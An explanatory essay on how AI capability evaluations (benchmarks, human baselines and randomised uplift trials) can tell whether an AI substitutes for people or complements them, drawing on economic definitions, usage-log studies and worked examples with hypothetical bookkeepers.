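# Telling substitution from complementarity in evaluations of AI capabilities

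## What capability evaluations measure, and where the person comes in

A capability evaluation tests how well an artificial intelligence (AI) system performs a kind of task, such as answering graduate-level chemistry questions or repairing faulty software. Developers and governments run these tests to compare systems and to judge whether a system could help someone do serious harm. Most of the systems tested are large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and answer requests in words or code.

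An AI system can improve the result of a task through substitution or complementarity. In substitution, the system does the work in a person's place, and anything the person still contributes adds little or nothing to the result. In complementarity, the person and the system each make the other's contribution more valuable, and together they achieve what neither could alone. An evaluation that records only the improvement doesn't show which occurred.

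### Benchmarks and human baselines

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that every model attempts under standard conditions. Each question or problem in it is a test item. A computer program can mark multiple-choice items. For items that ask for a plan or an analysis and have many acceptable answers, the designers write a rubric, which sets out what an answer must contain to earn each level of marks. A human expert or a second language model can apply the rubric. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) as a guide for outside testers. The guide counts an evaluation as automated when no person judges the individual answers. It cautions that automation leads testers to drift towards abilities that a machine can score easily, which may not be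 the ones they set out to measure.

Benchmarks take little effort to rerun when a new model appears. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends them particularly to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, but says they cannot meet every aim of evaluation.

A benchmark score measures how a model performs in a particular set-up. The same model may score much higher with better instructions, a search tool or more computing time per question. Testers call the work of drawing out a model's full ability "elicitation". In ordinary use, the person using the model does much of this work.

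A score of 10 percent might be poor or impressive, depending on how hard the test is. To help readers interpret scores, some benchmark designers have people attempt the same items and publish the result as a human baseline. They vary widely in how carefully they do this. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the AI developer OpenAI, draws its tasks from the work of professionals in 44 occupations, who average 14 years of experience, and compares the models' output with that of industry experts. Many other benchmarks have no human baseline. *HumanVQA* (2026) includes an audit of 101 reports on benchmarks for models that interpret images. Of these, 52 gave no human baseline, and only one of the 49 that did stated a time limit for the people who took the test.

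A benchmark with a human baseline gives one score for the AI and one for people. By convention, researchers regard a problem as solved once the best system, working alone, beats the people. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) object to this convention in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*. This comparison tests whether an AI can do a task instead of a person, and they would rather measure how much more effectively a person can reach a goal together with an AI. They worry, partly on economic grounds, that a field that rewards systems for beating people will tend to build replacements for people. Readers who doubt this claim about incentives can still accept the narrower point that a solo score and a human baseline show only whether an AI can replace a person at a task. Kulveit and colleagues would still keep solo tests for inexpensive screening and for systems, such as self-driving cars,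 that have to be safe on their own.

### Uplift studies and randomised trials

In an uplift study, people do the tasks, and the researchers vary whether they have the AI. Uplift is how much better people do with the AI than with ordinary tools such as web search. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 16 researchers who have run such studies, calls the name a misnomer because the effect may be zero or negative. Organisations also use the word differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of standards for the field, avoids "uplift" as a main label and lists conflicting senses in its glossary and introduction. OpenAI, for instance, has used the word for the improvement from one model version to the next.

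Fifteen of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees were randomised controlled trials, with between under 20 and nearly 5,000 participants. In such a trial, researchers assign the AI to participants at random. If people chose for themselves, those who took it up might be quicker learners or more desperate, and nobody could tell whether the AI or those traits explained their scores. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, both in traits that the researchers measured and in traits they never thought of. A difference in scores too large to attribute to chance is then evidence that the AI caused it, provided that nothing else made the groups differ during the trial.

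The control group, which works without the AI, is easy to confuse with a human baseline, but Paskov and colleagues distinguish the two. A baseline is a reference point that may come from different people, tested in a different year under different rules. A control group comes from the same sample as the group with the AI and works under the same rules, which justifies subtracting one group's average from the other's. Control participants can usually use the internet, which may now give them AI help too. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, points out that search engines increasingly include AI and that participants in longer studies may consult a commercial chatbot after hours. If that help is useful, it raises the control group's score and shrinks the apparent uplift.

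AI researchers took the randomised trial from medicine and other fields with a longer experimental tradition. Its most common form, according to the *CONSORT 2025 statement* (2025), a guideline for reporting trials, has two parallel groups. Two groups are enough for a drug because it has no effect to measure without a patient. An AI system can take the test without a person, so a trial that copies the medical design leaves out the AI system's score on its own.

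### One task under three conditions

In a hypothetical study, 200 bookkeepers each check the same 100 sets of company accounts, with one error planted in each set. Half of the bookkeepers, chosen at random, work with an AI, and the other half use ordinary tools. The average score is 40 errors found without the AI and 70 with it, an uplift of 30. With groups of this size, a difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

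Suppose the AI also does the same accounts without a bookkeeper. The study then has three conditions: human alone (H), AI alone (A) and human with AI (HA). Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend these as the minimum for studies of whether AI helps people cause harm, and the same reasoning applies to bookkeeping. H is still 40 and HA is still 70, so whether the result points to substitution or complementarity depends on the score for A.

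| People alone (H) | AI alone (A) | People with the AI (HA) | HA against the better of H and A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 30 | 70 | 30 higher |
| 40 | 70 | 70 | level |
| 40 | 90 | 70 | 20 lower |

If the AI alone finds 30 errors, it does worse than the bookkeepers, but adding it raises their score from 40 to 70. Neither reaches 70 alone, which is the pattern of complementarity. Since 70 is 40 plus 30, the AI may have found 30 errors that bookkeepers always miss, with the bookkeepers recognising each find as sound. Or the bookkeepers may have asked good questions that led the AI to errors it would never have found from a bare instruction. In that case part of the gain is elicitation, and a tester who prompted the AI as skilfully might have measured an A well above 30.

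If A is 70, the same trial result means that the bookkeepers did exactly as well with the AI as the AI did alone. The simplest explanation is that they copied its answers. Vaccaro and colleagues want the AI-alone condition largely to catch results that are "simply the model's output relayed through a human". Copying would be substitution, because the bookkeepers' own ability, which finds 40 errors without the AI, would have added nothing to the average. But bookkeepers who caught ten errors the AI missed and wrongly rejected ten it found would also average 70, and only a record of individual accounts would distinguish the two cases.

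If A is 90, the bookkeepers do worse with the AI than the AI does alone. Perhaps they overruled it when it was right, or never showed it some of the accounts. A two-group trial would still show a benefit, since they beat their unaided colleagues by 30. In terms of capability, this is also substitution, because the AI can do the work and the people on average make the results worse. The measured uplift is therefore smaller than what the bookkeepers would have gained by accepting every answer.

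A trial assigns access to the AI, but some people with access will ignore it, so the average of 70 may include bookkeepers who never used it. If 25 of the 100 bookkeepers never opened the program and scored 40 like the control group, the other 75 must have averaged 80. Offering the AI then led to 30 more errors found on average, while the effect among those who used it was 40 more. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that researchers report the two effects separately. If the AI finds 70 errors by itself, the whole group's average looks like relaying, but the average for actual users is ten errors better than the AI's score.

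Ordinary evaluations each measure part of this. A benchmark records A and, if it has a baseline, something like H. With A at 30, a benchmark with a baseline would place the AI ten errors behind people, and a reader might reasonably conclude that bookkeepers have no use for it. A two-group trial records H and HA, which are the same in every row of the table.

Some researchers have begun to measure how people perform with AI as well. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) follows up a benchmark on reproducing the computations behind published papers, where scores had no room left to rise. It adds a small randomised trial of whether AI agents (systems that carry out many steps on their own) help people do this work. *CentaurEval* (2025), a programming benchmark, takes a more direct approach and defines separate scores for the human, the agent and the team.

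### Who needs to know the difference

An employer who saw only the two-group trial would buy the AI in every version of the example, but the trial wouldn't help them decide what to do about the bookkeepers. With A at 30, dismissing the bookkeepers would cut the number of errors found from 70 to 30. With A at 90, keeping them in charge of the final answer means finding 20 fewer errors while still paying their wages. Patwardhan and colleagues examine whether models under human oversight could do professional tasks faster and more cheaply than unaided experts. This is useful to a firm, but the firm will also want to know what the oversight adds. Economists have the same interest on a larger scale, because technologies that complement labour tend to raise wages and those that replace it can depress them.

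Kulveit and colleagues mention medical-imaging systems that pair a radiologist with a neural network so that fewer cases of disease are missed. The pairing helps to the extent that the two miss different cases and somebody can tell which is right. If the radiologist just confirms the network's report, the patient has in effect had one reading, though the hospital may believe there were two.

For those who judge whether a model makes a dangerous act easier, the difference affects whom they should worry about. Suppose the planted errors were steps in planning an attack and the scores were the same. If A is 30, the 70 depends on what people contribute, and a test of the AI alone would miss most of the danger. If A is 90, a person's own skill matters much less. Someone with little training who follows the model's output might do better than the trial's participants, who second-guessed it, so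 the trial would understate the risk. Developers commit to stronger safeguards when a model reaches certain capability thresholds, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* criticises many of these thresholds for not making clear whether the human in the comparison already has AI help.

Running the AI alone costs little compared with recruiting 200 bookkeepers, so evaluators can often get the missing score. But three averages may not be enough, because testers may fail to draw out what a model can do and people differ in what they contribute when using it. Can anyone build an evaluation that reliably distinguishes substitution from complementarity, and what would it have to measure?

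## What substitutes and complements are

Economists have long asked whether machines replace workers or assist them. They define the difference in several ways, and an AI can be a complement under one definition and a substitute under another. Three of these definitions matter for evaluations.

### How easily one input replaces another

Think of a finished piece of work as the output of two inputs, L hours of human work and M units of AI work. A production function is a formula that gives the output, Y, for any amounts of the two. Economists often use one with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

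Y = [a·L^ρ + (1 − a)·M^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets the importance of human work. The exponent ρ, which can take any value up to 1, determines how well AI work can replace human work. The elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), is easier to interpret. If AI becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to human work, a firm that minimises its costs raises its ratio of AI to human work by about σ percent.

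When ρ is 0.9, σ is 10 and the inputs are near-perfect substitutes. When ρ is −9, σ is 0.1 and the inputs are close to strict complements, like left and right shoes, where more of one is useless without more of the other. The conventional dividing line between substitutes and complements is σ = 1, the value σ approaches as ρ nears zero.

Suppose the two inputs have equal weight. At the start, 100 hours of human work and 100 units of AI work produce 100 units of output, whatever σ is. One more hour of human work would add 0.5 units. If people received 0.5 units for each hour they worked, they would get half the output. Then AI work quadruples to 400 units while human hours stay the same.

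| Elasticity (σ) | Output | Output with no human work | Added by one more human hour | People's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 245 | 185 | 0.55 | 22% |
| 1 | 200 | 0 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 108 | 0 | 1.08 | almost 100% |

If AI and human work are near-perfect substitutes, the AI would still produce 185 of the 245 units if people did no work. Adding 300 units of AI work raises output by only 8 when the two are near-strict complements, because there aren't enough human hours to go with the extra AI work.

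This definition is close to the everyday question of whether an AI can take over the work, but it is hard to apply to an evaluation because a two-group trial varies only one of the inputs. To estimate σ, a researcher would have to vary both, or observe how firms change their mix of inputs as prices change.

Output in this formula is also a quantity, so even perfect substitutes can produce more together than either does alone. Two equally good bookkeepers are perfect substitutes, and together they get through twice as many accounts as one. If a bookkeeper and an AI also get through twice as many accounts as the bookkeeper alone, that isn't evidence of complementarity, because a second bookkeeper would have added as much.

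### Whether more AI makes human work worth more

Another definition uses the marginal product of human work, the extra output from one more hour. The AI is a complement if adding AI work raises that marginal product, meaning that the cross-partial derivative, ∂²Y/∂L∂M, is positive. This seems like the right test because it measures whether one kind of work makes the other more valuable.

The trouble is visible in the table. An extra human hour is worth more after the AI expands in every row, including the row for near-perfect substitutes. This isn't a quirk of the CES formula. Assume constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling both inputs doubles the output. The marginal product of an hour then depends only on the ratio of AI to human work, so raising both inputs by 1 percent leaves it unchanged. But the extra human hours, taken alone, lower it, because the same AI work now has to serve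 more hours. The extra AI work must therefore raise it by the same amount. In symbols:

L·(∂²Y/∂L²) + M·(∂²Y/∂L∂M) = 0

The first term is negative whenever human work has diminishing returns, so the second has to be positive. Its size depends on the elasticity:

∂²Y/∂L∂M = (∂Y/∂L)·(∂Y/∂M) / (σY)

This is positive for every finite σ as long as both inputs are productive. So with two inputs and constant returns, more AI always raises the marginal product of human work, and the fact that it rises cannot distinguish substitutes from complements. The size of the rise is more informative. In the table, it is 9 percent for near-perfect substitutes and 116 percent for near-strict complements.

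The sign of the cross-partial does vary when returns aren't constant, as on any test with a fixed number of items. The hypothetical bookkeepers find 40 of 100 planted errors alone. Nobody finds any errors if nobody checks, so the counterpart of the cross-partial in scores is the pair's score minus the score of each alone, HA − H − A. If the pair finds 70, the result is zero when the AI alone finds 30 and −40 when the AI alone finds 70.

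Now suppose the AI finds 70 errors and the bookkeepers catch 12 of the 30 it missed. The pair finds 82, more than either finds alone. But the bookkeepers now add only 12 to the total, compared with 40 without the AI, so the AI is a substitute by the cross-partial test. Kulveit and colleagues use a looser standard for human–AI teams, asking whether the team achieves what neither member could alone, or does so significantly better. The looser standard is the only workable one on a scored test. Since the bookkeepers find 40 errors alone and the AI finds 70, a positive cross-partial would require the pair to find more than 110 errors out of 100.

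### Tasks within a job

Both definitions treat human work as a single unit. Task-based models instead divide a job into tasks, each of which a person or a machine can perform. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) credits this approach chiefly to the economist David Autor and his co-authors. In these models, a machine that takes over a task completely replaces the person in that task, so any complementarity comes from the tasks the person still does.

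Suppose a bookkeeper spends six hours checking each client's accounts and two hours explaining the errors to the client. An AI takes over the checking and does it perfectly, so the bookkeeper can now serve four clients in an eight-hour day instead of one. The AI has replaced them in one task and quadrupled the value of their time in the other. Whether bookkeepers benefit depends on demand. A firm with a fixed number of clients needs only a quarter as many bookkeepers.

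Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed a version in which automation can also create new tasks for people. Displacement from old tasks lowers demand for labour, while the new tasks raise it. Kulveit and colleagues summarise Acemoglu and Restrepo's work as saying that innovation too focused on substitution can hold down productivity growth as well as wages.

How much the remaining tasks gain in value also depends on an elasticity, this time between tasks. Anthropic (2026) tried different values in the January edition of its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use its AI system, Claude. It combined its estimates of the time saved on single tasks with a CES function for each occupation. At an elasticity of 1, AI would add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth over the next decade. At 0.5, the tasks that AI speeds up least become bottlenecks, and the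 figure falls to between 0.7 and 0.9. At 1.5, workers can shift towards the tasks where AI helps most, and the figure rises to between 2.2 and 2.6. None of these figures allows for the AI failing at a task, and doing so lowers them. Anthropic also cites an argument by Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb that partial automation can raise workers' income until the machine can do the whole job, because bottleneck tasks become more valuable.

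### The novice and the expert

An AI can complement one person by substituting for another. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents who received a conversational AI assistant at different times. Access to the assistant raised the number of issues they resolved per hour by 15 percent on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents improved in speed and quality, while the most experienced and skilled became slightly faster but did slightly lower-quality work. An earlier version of the paper reported an average gain of 14 percent and a gain of 34 percent for novices and low-skilled agents.

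Suppose a novice resolves 20 issues a day and an expert resolves 27. A gain of 34 percent brings the novice to almost 27. The assistant is a complement for the novice, since an hour of their work now produces a third more. But the novice with the assistant is a substitute for the expert, because a manager who would have paid extra for the expert can hire the novice instead. The likely mechanism, for which the paper describes its evidence as suggestive, is that the assistant spreads the practices of the abler agents to everyone else, so the novice works with something like a copy of the expert's know-how.

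It is less clear how much the novices themselves contribute, since someone who pasted in every suggestion would also resolve more issues. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report evidence that the assistant helped agents learn and improved their English, which pure copying wouldn't explain. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, reports results consistent with this pattern among the most skilled agents, including signs that AI can disrupt the way they work.

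Elsewhere, junior workers seem to be the ones replaced. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that a smaller share of the company's hiring went to junior technical positions as its use of AI agents grew. Output per person rose, and the scarce resource became the attention of people who have to follow what the agents produce. Even non-technical staff would need half the working week to read all of it. Hiring managers now put more weight on judgement and autonomy. This is only one company, and it sells the technology, but the contrast with customer support makes sense, because the support assistant supplied the experience that novices lacked, whereas Anthropic's agents supply technical labour and need someone to direct and check them.

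The people an AI replaces may be applicants a firm would otherwise have hired. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) reports interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude, who described few layoffs but reduced hiring. A trial among a firm's current staff could show that every participant does better with the AI and still miss the applicants the firm no longer needs.

### One step and the whole job

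The same person can also lose one step to an AI and gain from it over the whole job. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, give the example of a data scientist with five steps to complete: define the question, fetch the data, run the analysis, draft a report and present the findings. The person does the first and last steps by hand. The AI does the middle three, and the person checks only the draft. Demirer and colleagues call fetching and analysis "automated" because no person reviews the result before the AI moves on, and drafting "augmented" because someone verifies it.

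They call a run of steps like this a chain, and in a chain it can be a mistake to give each step to whoever does it better. Suppose the data scientist needs 30 minutes to run an analysis by hand and 40 minutes to check one that the AI ran. If that were the only step, the data scientist should do it. But suppose the AI is drafting the report anyway, and the data scientist needs to check only the draft, which takes 20 minutes whoever ran the analysis. The AI's draft is acceptable 90 percent of the time if it starts from the person's analysis and 80 percent if it starts from its own, and the AI tries again after each failure. Checking then takes an average of 22 minutes with the person's analysis and 25 with the AI's. Giving the analysis to the AI therefore adds about 3 minutes of checking but saves the 30 minutes of running it by hand.

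This works only if checking the final draft reveals faults in the steps nobody saw, which is a strong assumption for data analysis. Still, Demirer and colleagues find patterns in real workflows that fit their model. Among similar steps in different workflows, AI is more likely to perform those whose neighbouring steps it also performs. An evaluator who compared people and AI on each step separately would therefore get some of the division of labour wrong.

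The data scientist is more productive in the job as a whole, which so far looks like complementarity. In the longer run, the firm can redesign the job. Demirer and colleagues point out that it might hire one worker, possibly less skilled, to verify the AI's output. In that case, the steps that complemented the data scientist's skill would have helped make that skill unnecessary.

### What a usage log counts

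In the data scientist's job, drafting counts as "augmented" although the AI writes the entire draft. The same difficulty arises on a far larger scale in the Anthropic Economic Index, which sorts conversations with Claude into five patterns that fall into two groups. In the method Handa and colleagues describe, Claude picks the pattern that best fits each conversation.

| Pattern | Group | Example |
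|---|---|---|
| Directive | Automation | Format this documentation |
| Feedback loop | Automation | Fix this script; now it gives another error |
| Task iteration | Augmentation | Draft a marketing strategy; now add some metrics |
| Learning | Augmentation | Explain how neural networks work |
| Validation | Augmentation | Check the database query I wrote |

Claude classified 57 percent of a million conversations from December 2024 as augmentation and 43 percent as automation. Human raters agreed with 90.7 percent of a sample of 150 labels, so Claude seems to apply the categories much as people would.

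The instructions tell Claude to focus on how the person phrases requests and engages with the AI, not on who produced the result. If someone asks for a marketing strategy and then for some metrics, the conversation counts as augmentation, even though they may not have written any of it. A request to format technical documentation counts as automation, even if the person spent a month writing it and so did nearly all the work. Handa and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot see what users do with Claude's output. They note that people may edit it elsewhere, in which case the true share of augmentation would be higher.

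The totals also depend on which interactions count as augmentation. *The AI Skills Shift* (2026) uses data from the Index but counts feedback loops as augmentation, and reports 78.7 percent augmentation. Feedback loops account for 32.5 points of that, so counting them as automation, as Anthropic does, would reduce augmentation to 46.2 percent. (These shares come from 3,364 task-level patterns, so they aren't comparable with Anthropic's shares of conversations.) The choice of classifier also affects the totals. In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) ran two versions of Claude on the same data, and one labelled 49 percent of conversations as automation while the other labelled 45 percent.

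The latest edition, published in June (Anthropic, 2026), keeps the two groups. Its example of a feedback loop is a user who has an email edited and then asks for a more casual tone. This is hard to distinguish from the marketing strategy example in the table, which counts as task iteration and so belongs to the other group.

The June edition also compares ordinary chats with sessions in Claude Code, a product for handing over longer jobs. The median chat that produces a blog post or article takes 13 exchanges, while the median Claude Code session that produces one contains a single human prompt. Anthropic also observes that users take more turns on work typical of higher-paid occupations, and thinks this looks more like augmenting labour than displacing it. That may be right, but 13 exchanges could mean either that the user supplied ideas the AI lacked or that the AI took 13 attempts to do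 something simple. Finding out would require rerunning the opening request without the user's later messages and comparing the two posts.

### The unit, the person and the date

Whether an AI substitutes for people or complements them depends on the unit of work, the person and the date. The unit may be a step, a task or a job, and even for a single task the answer isn't always clear. *Global Automation Atlas* (Garg, Crosta and Baier, 2026) used a language model to judge 18,797 work tasks in 124 countries for exposure to automation of any kind, including AI. For roughly half of the exposed tasks, the model judged that the technology could plausibly either replace workers or augment them, with neither clearly more typical. The same task could also receive different labels in different countries, because machinery, digital records and the organisation of work differ. These are a model's judgements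 of what is feasible, so they are weak evidence of what firms actually do, but they are a reason not to give each task one permanent label.

The date matters partly because habits change. In the Economic Index, the share of directive conversations rose from 27 percent in January 2025 to 39 percent in August, then fell to 32 percent by November. Anthropic suggests that new product features may have encouraged more collaborative use. The mix of products also changes, which a record of chats alone would not show. Anthropic (2026) reported in the index's March edition that by February 2026 coding work was moving from the chat product into automated workflows that businesses build on Claude.

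Complementarity can also give way to substitution as AI improves. In Demirer and colleagues' model, a slightly better AI often doesn't change who does what, because the cheapest arrangement stays the same. Then one more small improvement makes it worthwhile to give the AI a longer chain of steps, and several steps pass from the person to the AI at once. A study finished just before that point could correctly find that people and AI complement each other in those steps, and be out of date with the next release.

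## Designing a study that can separate the two

Because the balance between substitution and complementarity shifts with the task, the people and the date, a study can measure it for only one combination at a time. From the scores for people alone (H), the AI alone (A) and people with the AI (HA), Vaccaro and colleagues calculate two ratios:

U = HA/H

S = HA/max(H, A)

U is uplift expressed as a ratio. S, the synergy ratio, compares people who have the AI with either people alone or the AI alone, whichever does better.

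### Reading the two ratios

The scores in this table are invented percentages of tasks completed.

| H | A | HA | U | S | What the scores suggest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | 60 | 3 | 1 | People relay the AI's answers |
| 20 | 80 | 60 | 3 | 0.75 | Loss in use: people get less from the AI than it can do alone |
| 20 | 40 | 60 | 3 | 1.5 | Synergy |
| 0 | 60 | 60 | infinite | 1 | People gain a new ability, probably the AI's own |
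| 0 | 0 | 10 | infinite | infinite | People gain a new ability that the AI also lacks alone |
| 20 | 10 | 15 | 0.75 | 0.75 | The AI makes people worse |

The first three rows, all with a U of 3, correspond to the three versions of the bookkeeping example. Loss in use occurs in practice. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, but that the models alone often did better than the novices using them.

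When nobody succeeds without the AI, H is zero and U has no finite value. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a "novel-capability flag" that calls for the highest level of scrutiny. That seems right for judging danger, but the flag doesn't distinguish substitution from complementarity, because it applies whether or not the AI can do the tasks alone. It can also result from chance. If none of 20 people succeeds alone, the true success rate could still be as high as 14 percent, and two successes among 20 people with the AI could easily be due to chance.

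U also has a ceiling when the score is a percentage. People who complete 40 percent of the tasks alone can't improve by more than a factor of 2.5. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold rise as an example of the smallest effect that should worry a safety evaluator, but no AI could produce one if people already complete more than 20 percent of the tasks alone. Reporting the difference in percentage points alongside the ratio avoids this problem.

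S can exceed 1 even if neither the AI nor people do better on any single task. Suppose half the tasks are calculations, where the AI scores 80 and people score 20, and half are interviews, where the scores are reversed. Each averages 50 alone. If the AI does the calculations and people do the interviews, they average 80 together, and S is 1.6. The pair does better on the whole test than either could alone, even though one has replaced the other within each kind of task. An evaluator should therefore calculate S for each kind of task as well as for the whole test.

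### Equal averages, different items

Item-level scores are needed because people with the AI can match its average while succeeding on different items, as in the bookkeeping example. These scores also show how much could be gained by combining the two. Suppose people alone solve 50 of 100 problems and the AI alone solves 60. If the AI's 60 include all of the people's 50, a pair that always picks the right answer when either member has it will solve 60. If the two sets share only ten problems, the same pair could solve all 100. A synergy ratio of 1 would therefore be the best result possible from choosing between answers in the first case, but 40 problems short of it in the second.

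*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) uses item scores to test for substitution. The data are 667 people's answers to 396 multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each person answered some questions alone and then others with one of two chatbots that are now old, GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. If people just hand the question over and adopt the AI's answer, they shouldn't improve on questions the AI gets wrong on its own. Differences between people in how well they use the AI should then show up mainly on questions it can solve, and people who do well with it on those questions shouldn't be especially likely to do well with it on the others.

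None of the three held. People still improved on questions that the AI alone got right less than half the time. The gain was equivalent to going from a 50 percent chance of a right answer to 69 percent, compared with 80 percent on the questions the AI could solve. Gains varied from person to person almost as much on the questions the AI failed as on the ones it could solve, and people who gained most on one set tended to gain most on the other (a correlation of 0.80).

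Riedl and Weidmann checked whether their method finds synergy everywhere by applying it to an older experiment, in which 1,621 people saw an AI's recommendation and an explanation but couldn't reply to it. In that experiment, people with the AI did worse than people alone on every item the AI got wrong.

### How the AI takes the test

The weak point is the score for the AI alone. Riedl and Weidmann's data come from *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025), which tested each model in more than one way. Riedl and Weidmann use the version in which the model saw a few solved examples and then had to reply with a single letter. GPT-4o scored 71 percent on this test, and people using it did better. But in the chat window GPT-4o could write out its working, which helps a great deal in mathematics.

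Chang and colleagues also gave the models only the question and allowed answers of any length. On this test, GPT-4o alone did significantly better on the mathematics questions than people using it. Across all subjects, people with GPT-4o scored below the model on 57 percent of questions and above it on 15 percent. So the same conversations look like synergy or loss in use, depending on which test of the model alone is used for A.

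This also weakens the item-level result. GPT-4o could probably have solved some of the questions it "could not solve" if it had worked through them before answering, and a person who copied its answers would have gained on those too. The older experiment doesn't settle the matter, because its participants saw one fixed recommendation per item, and the researchers knew for certain when it was wrong.

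Some of the gain remains under the stricter test. Chang and colleagues looked at questions that a person using the model answered correctly, but that the model answering freely on its own got right in fewer than 5 of 50 attempts. In nearly half of these conversations, the model had given the person the right answer, apparently because the person asked in a better way. In the rest, the person reached the answer without getting it from the model, though some must have guessed, since each question had only four options.

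The AI working alone should have the same tools, settings and room to answer as the AI that people use. Better still, testers could run it twice, once with the bare task and once with the best prompts and tools they can devise. If people using the AI beat the first score but only match the second, they contributed elicitation, which a skilled tester or a better product could supply without them. If they beat both, they probably contributed knowledge or judgement that the AI lacked.

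### Catching a relayed answer

When HA equals A, transcripts can show whether people relayed the AI's answers. Chang and colleagues had a language model read the conversations and count those in which the user repeated the question almost word for word, the chatbot answered and the user submitted that answer. Only 34 percent did. The other 66 percent were not necessarily collaboration, because someone who asked for help with half of a problem, then the other half, and copied the result would not count as relaying but might have added nothing.

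A more direct check is a relay arm, a group of participants who paste each task into the chat unchanged and submit whatever comes back. They use the same interface, model and settings as the people who are free to work as they like, so any difference between the groups comes from how the free group chooses to work. If the free group scores no higher and succeeds on the same items, the obvious explanation is that its members are relaying too. Relaying takes no skill, so a script can replace the participants in the relay arm at almost no cost.

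*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* favours chat logs, screen recordings and interviews for finding out how an AI produces its effect. Its 33 guidelines cover whether a study measures what it claims to, whether the AI caused the difference, how far the result generalises, whether the statistics support it and whether others can check it. But its list of possible comparisons for the AI group includes only having no tool, a dummy interface, a different tool or standard practice, and omits the AI working alone. A careful team could therefore follow this advice and still be unable to tell whether its participants added anything to what the AI could do without them.

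### Varying skill, time and the AI

Three averages describe only one group of people with one AI. Extra study arms can show how the result changes when people or the AI contribute more.

If an AI does the work, experts and beginners should get similar scores with it, however far apart they are alone. In Riedl and Weidmann's study, the spread between strong and weak participants shrank by 59 percent with the AI but did not disappear, and ability at answering questions alone counted for a little under half as much. They acknowledge that part of this is a ceiling effect, because the strongest participants had few wrong answers left to correct. They also estimate each person's ability to work with the AI and find only a moderate correlation, 0.34, with ability alone. A study that sorted participants by subject knowledge would therefore miss much of what makes some of them better with the AI.

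Experts differ from beginners in ways other than expertise, such as age and patience, and researchers can't remove those differences by assigning expertise at random. Randomly assigning training, either in the subject or in using the AI, gives a cleaner comparison over a narrower range of skill.

Time is easier to assign. Suppose that without the AI, a second hour of work raises people's average score from 20 to 30. If people with the AI score 60 after one hour and still 60 after two, the second hour adds nothing, as we would expect if the AI were doing the work. If their score rises from 60 to 80, the second hour adds twice as much with the AI as without it. This is the economists' cross-partial test applied to scores, and it requires four groups, one for each combination of time and access. The test fails near the top of the scale, where people who already score 95 can gain little from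 another hour, however useful their work is.

Varying the AI model also tests whether people only relay its answers. If they do, people using a model that scores 25 points higher alone should score about 25 points higher themselves. In Chang and colleagues' study, GPT-4o outscored Llama-3.1-8B by that much when both could answer freely. Among people using the models, the gap shrank to nine points, or to five if they had first attempted the question themselves, so relaying can't be the whole explanation. The gap could shrink because people correct the weaker model or because they fail to use some of what the stronger one can do, and the transcripts contain examples of both.

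In one arm of the same study, people answered each question alone and then again with the chatbot. They corrected 54 percent of their wrong answers and changed 10 percent of their right answers to wrong ones. Comparing each person's answers before and after using the chatbot is more precise than comparing different people, but answering alone first may change how people then use the AI.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) separates two kinds of help by varying when participants get the model. The framework, developed largely at Amazon, tests whether a model helps non-experts plan attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. One group plans without the model on the first day and revises with it on the second. Another group never has the model, and a third has it from the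 start. Comparing the third group's plans with the other groups' first-day plans measures how much the model helps people create a plan. Comparing the first group's two versions measures how much it helps them improve one.

The distinction is useful here because a reviser brings a finished piece of work to the AI, while someone starting from nothing may bring very little. But nobody in this design revises a plan without the model, so some of the improvement on the second day may come from having more time. Riedl and Weidmann had the same worry because the AI always came last in their data, but they could compare the results with those of people who had answered a second round of questions alone. Those people did slightly worse the second time, probably from fatigue. To make the same check, Gupta and colleagues would need a group that revises with a search engine. They would also need plans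 written by the model alone, which none of their three groups provides.

### How many people it takes

The power of a study is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect is real. For a comparison of two success rates, p₁ and p₂, the approximate number of people in each group is:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The constant 7.85 gives 80 percent power with the usual two-sided 5 percent limit on false alarms. Suppose 5 percent of people succeed without the AI. To detect a doubling to 10 percent, a study needs 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.09) / 0.0025, or about 430 people in each group. A fivefold rise to 25 percent needs only about 46. (With so few successes, an exact test would need somewhat more.)

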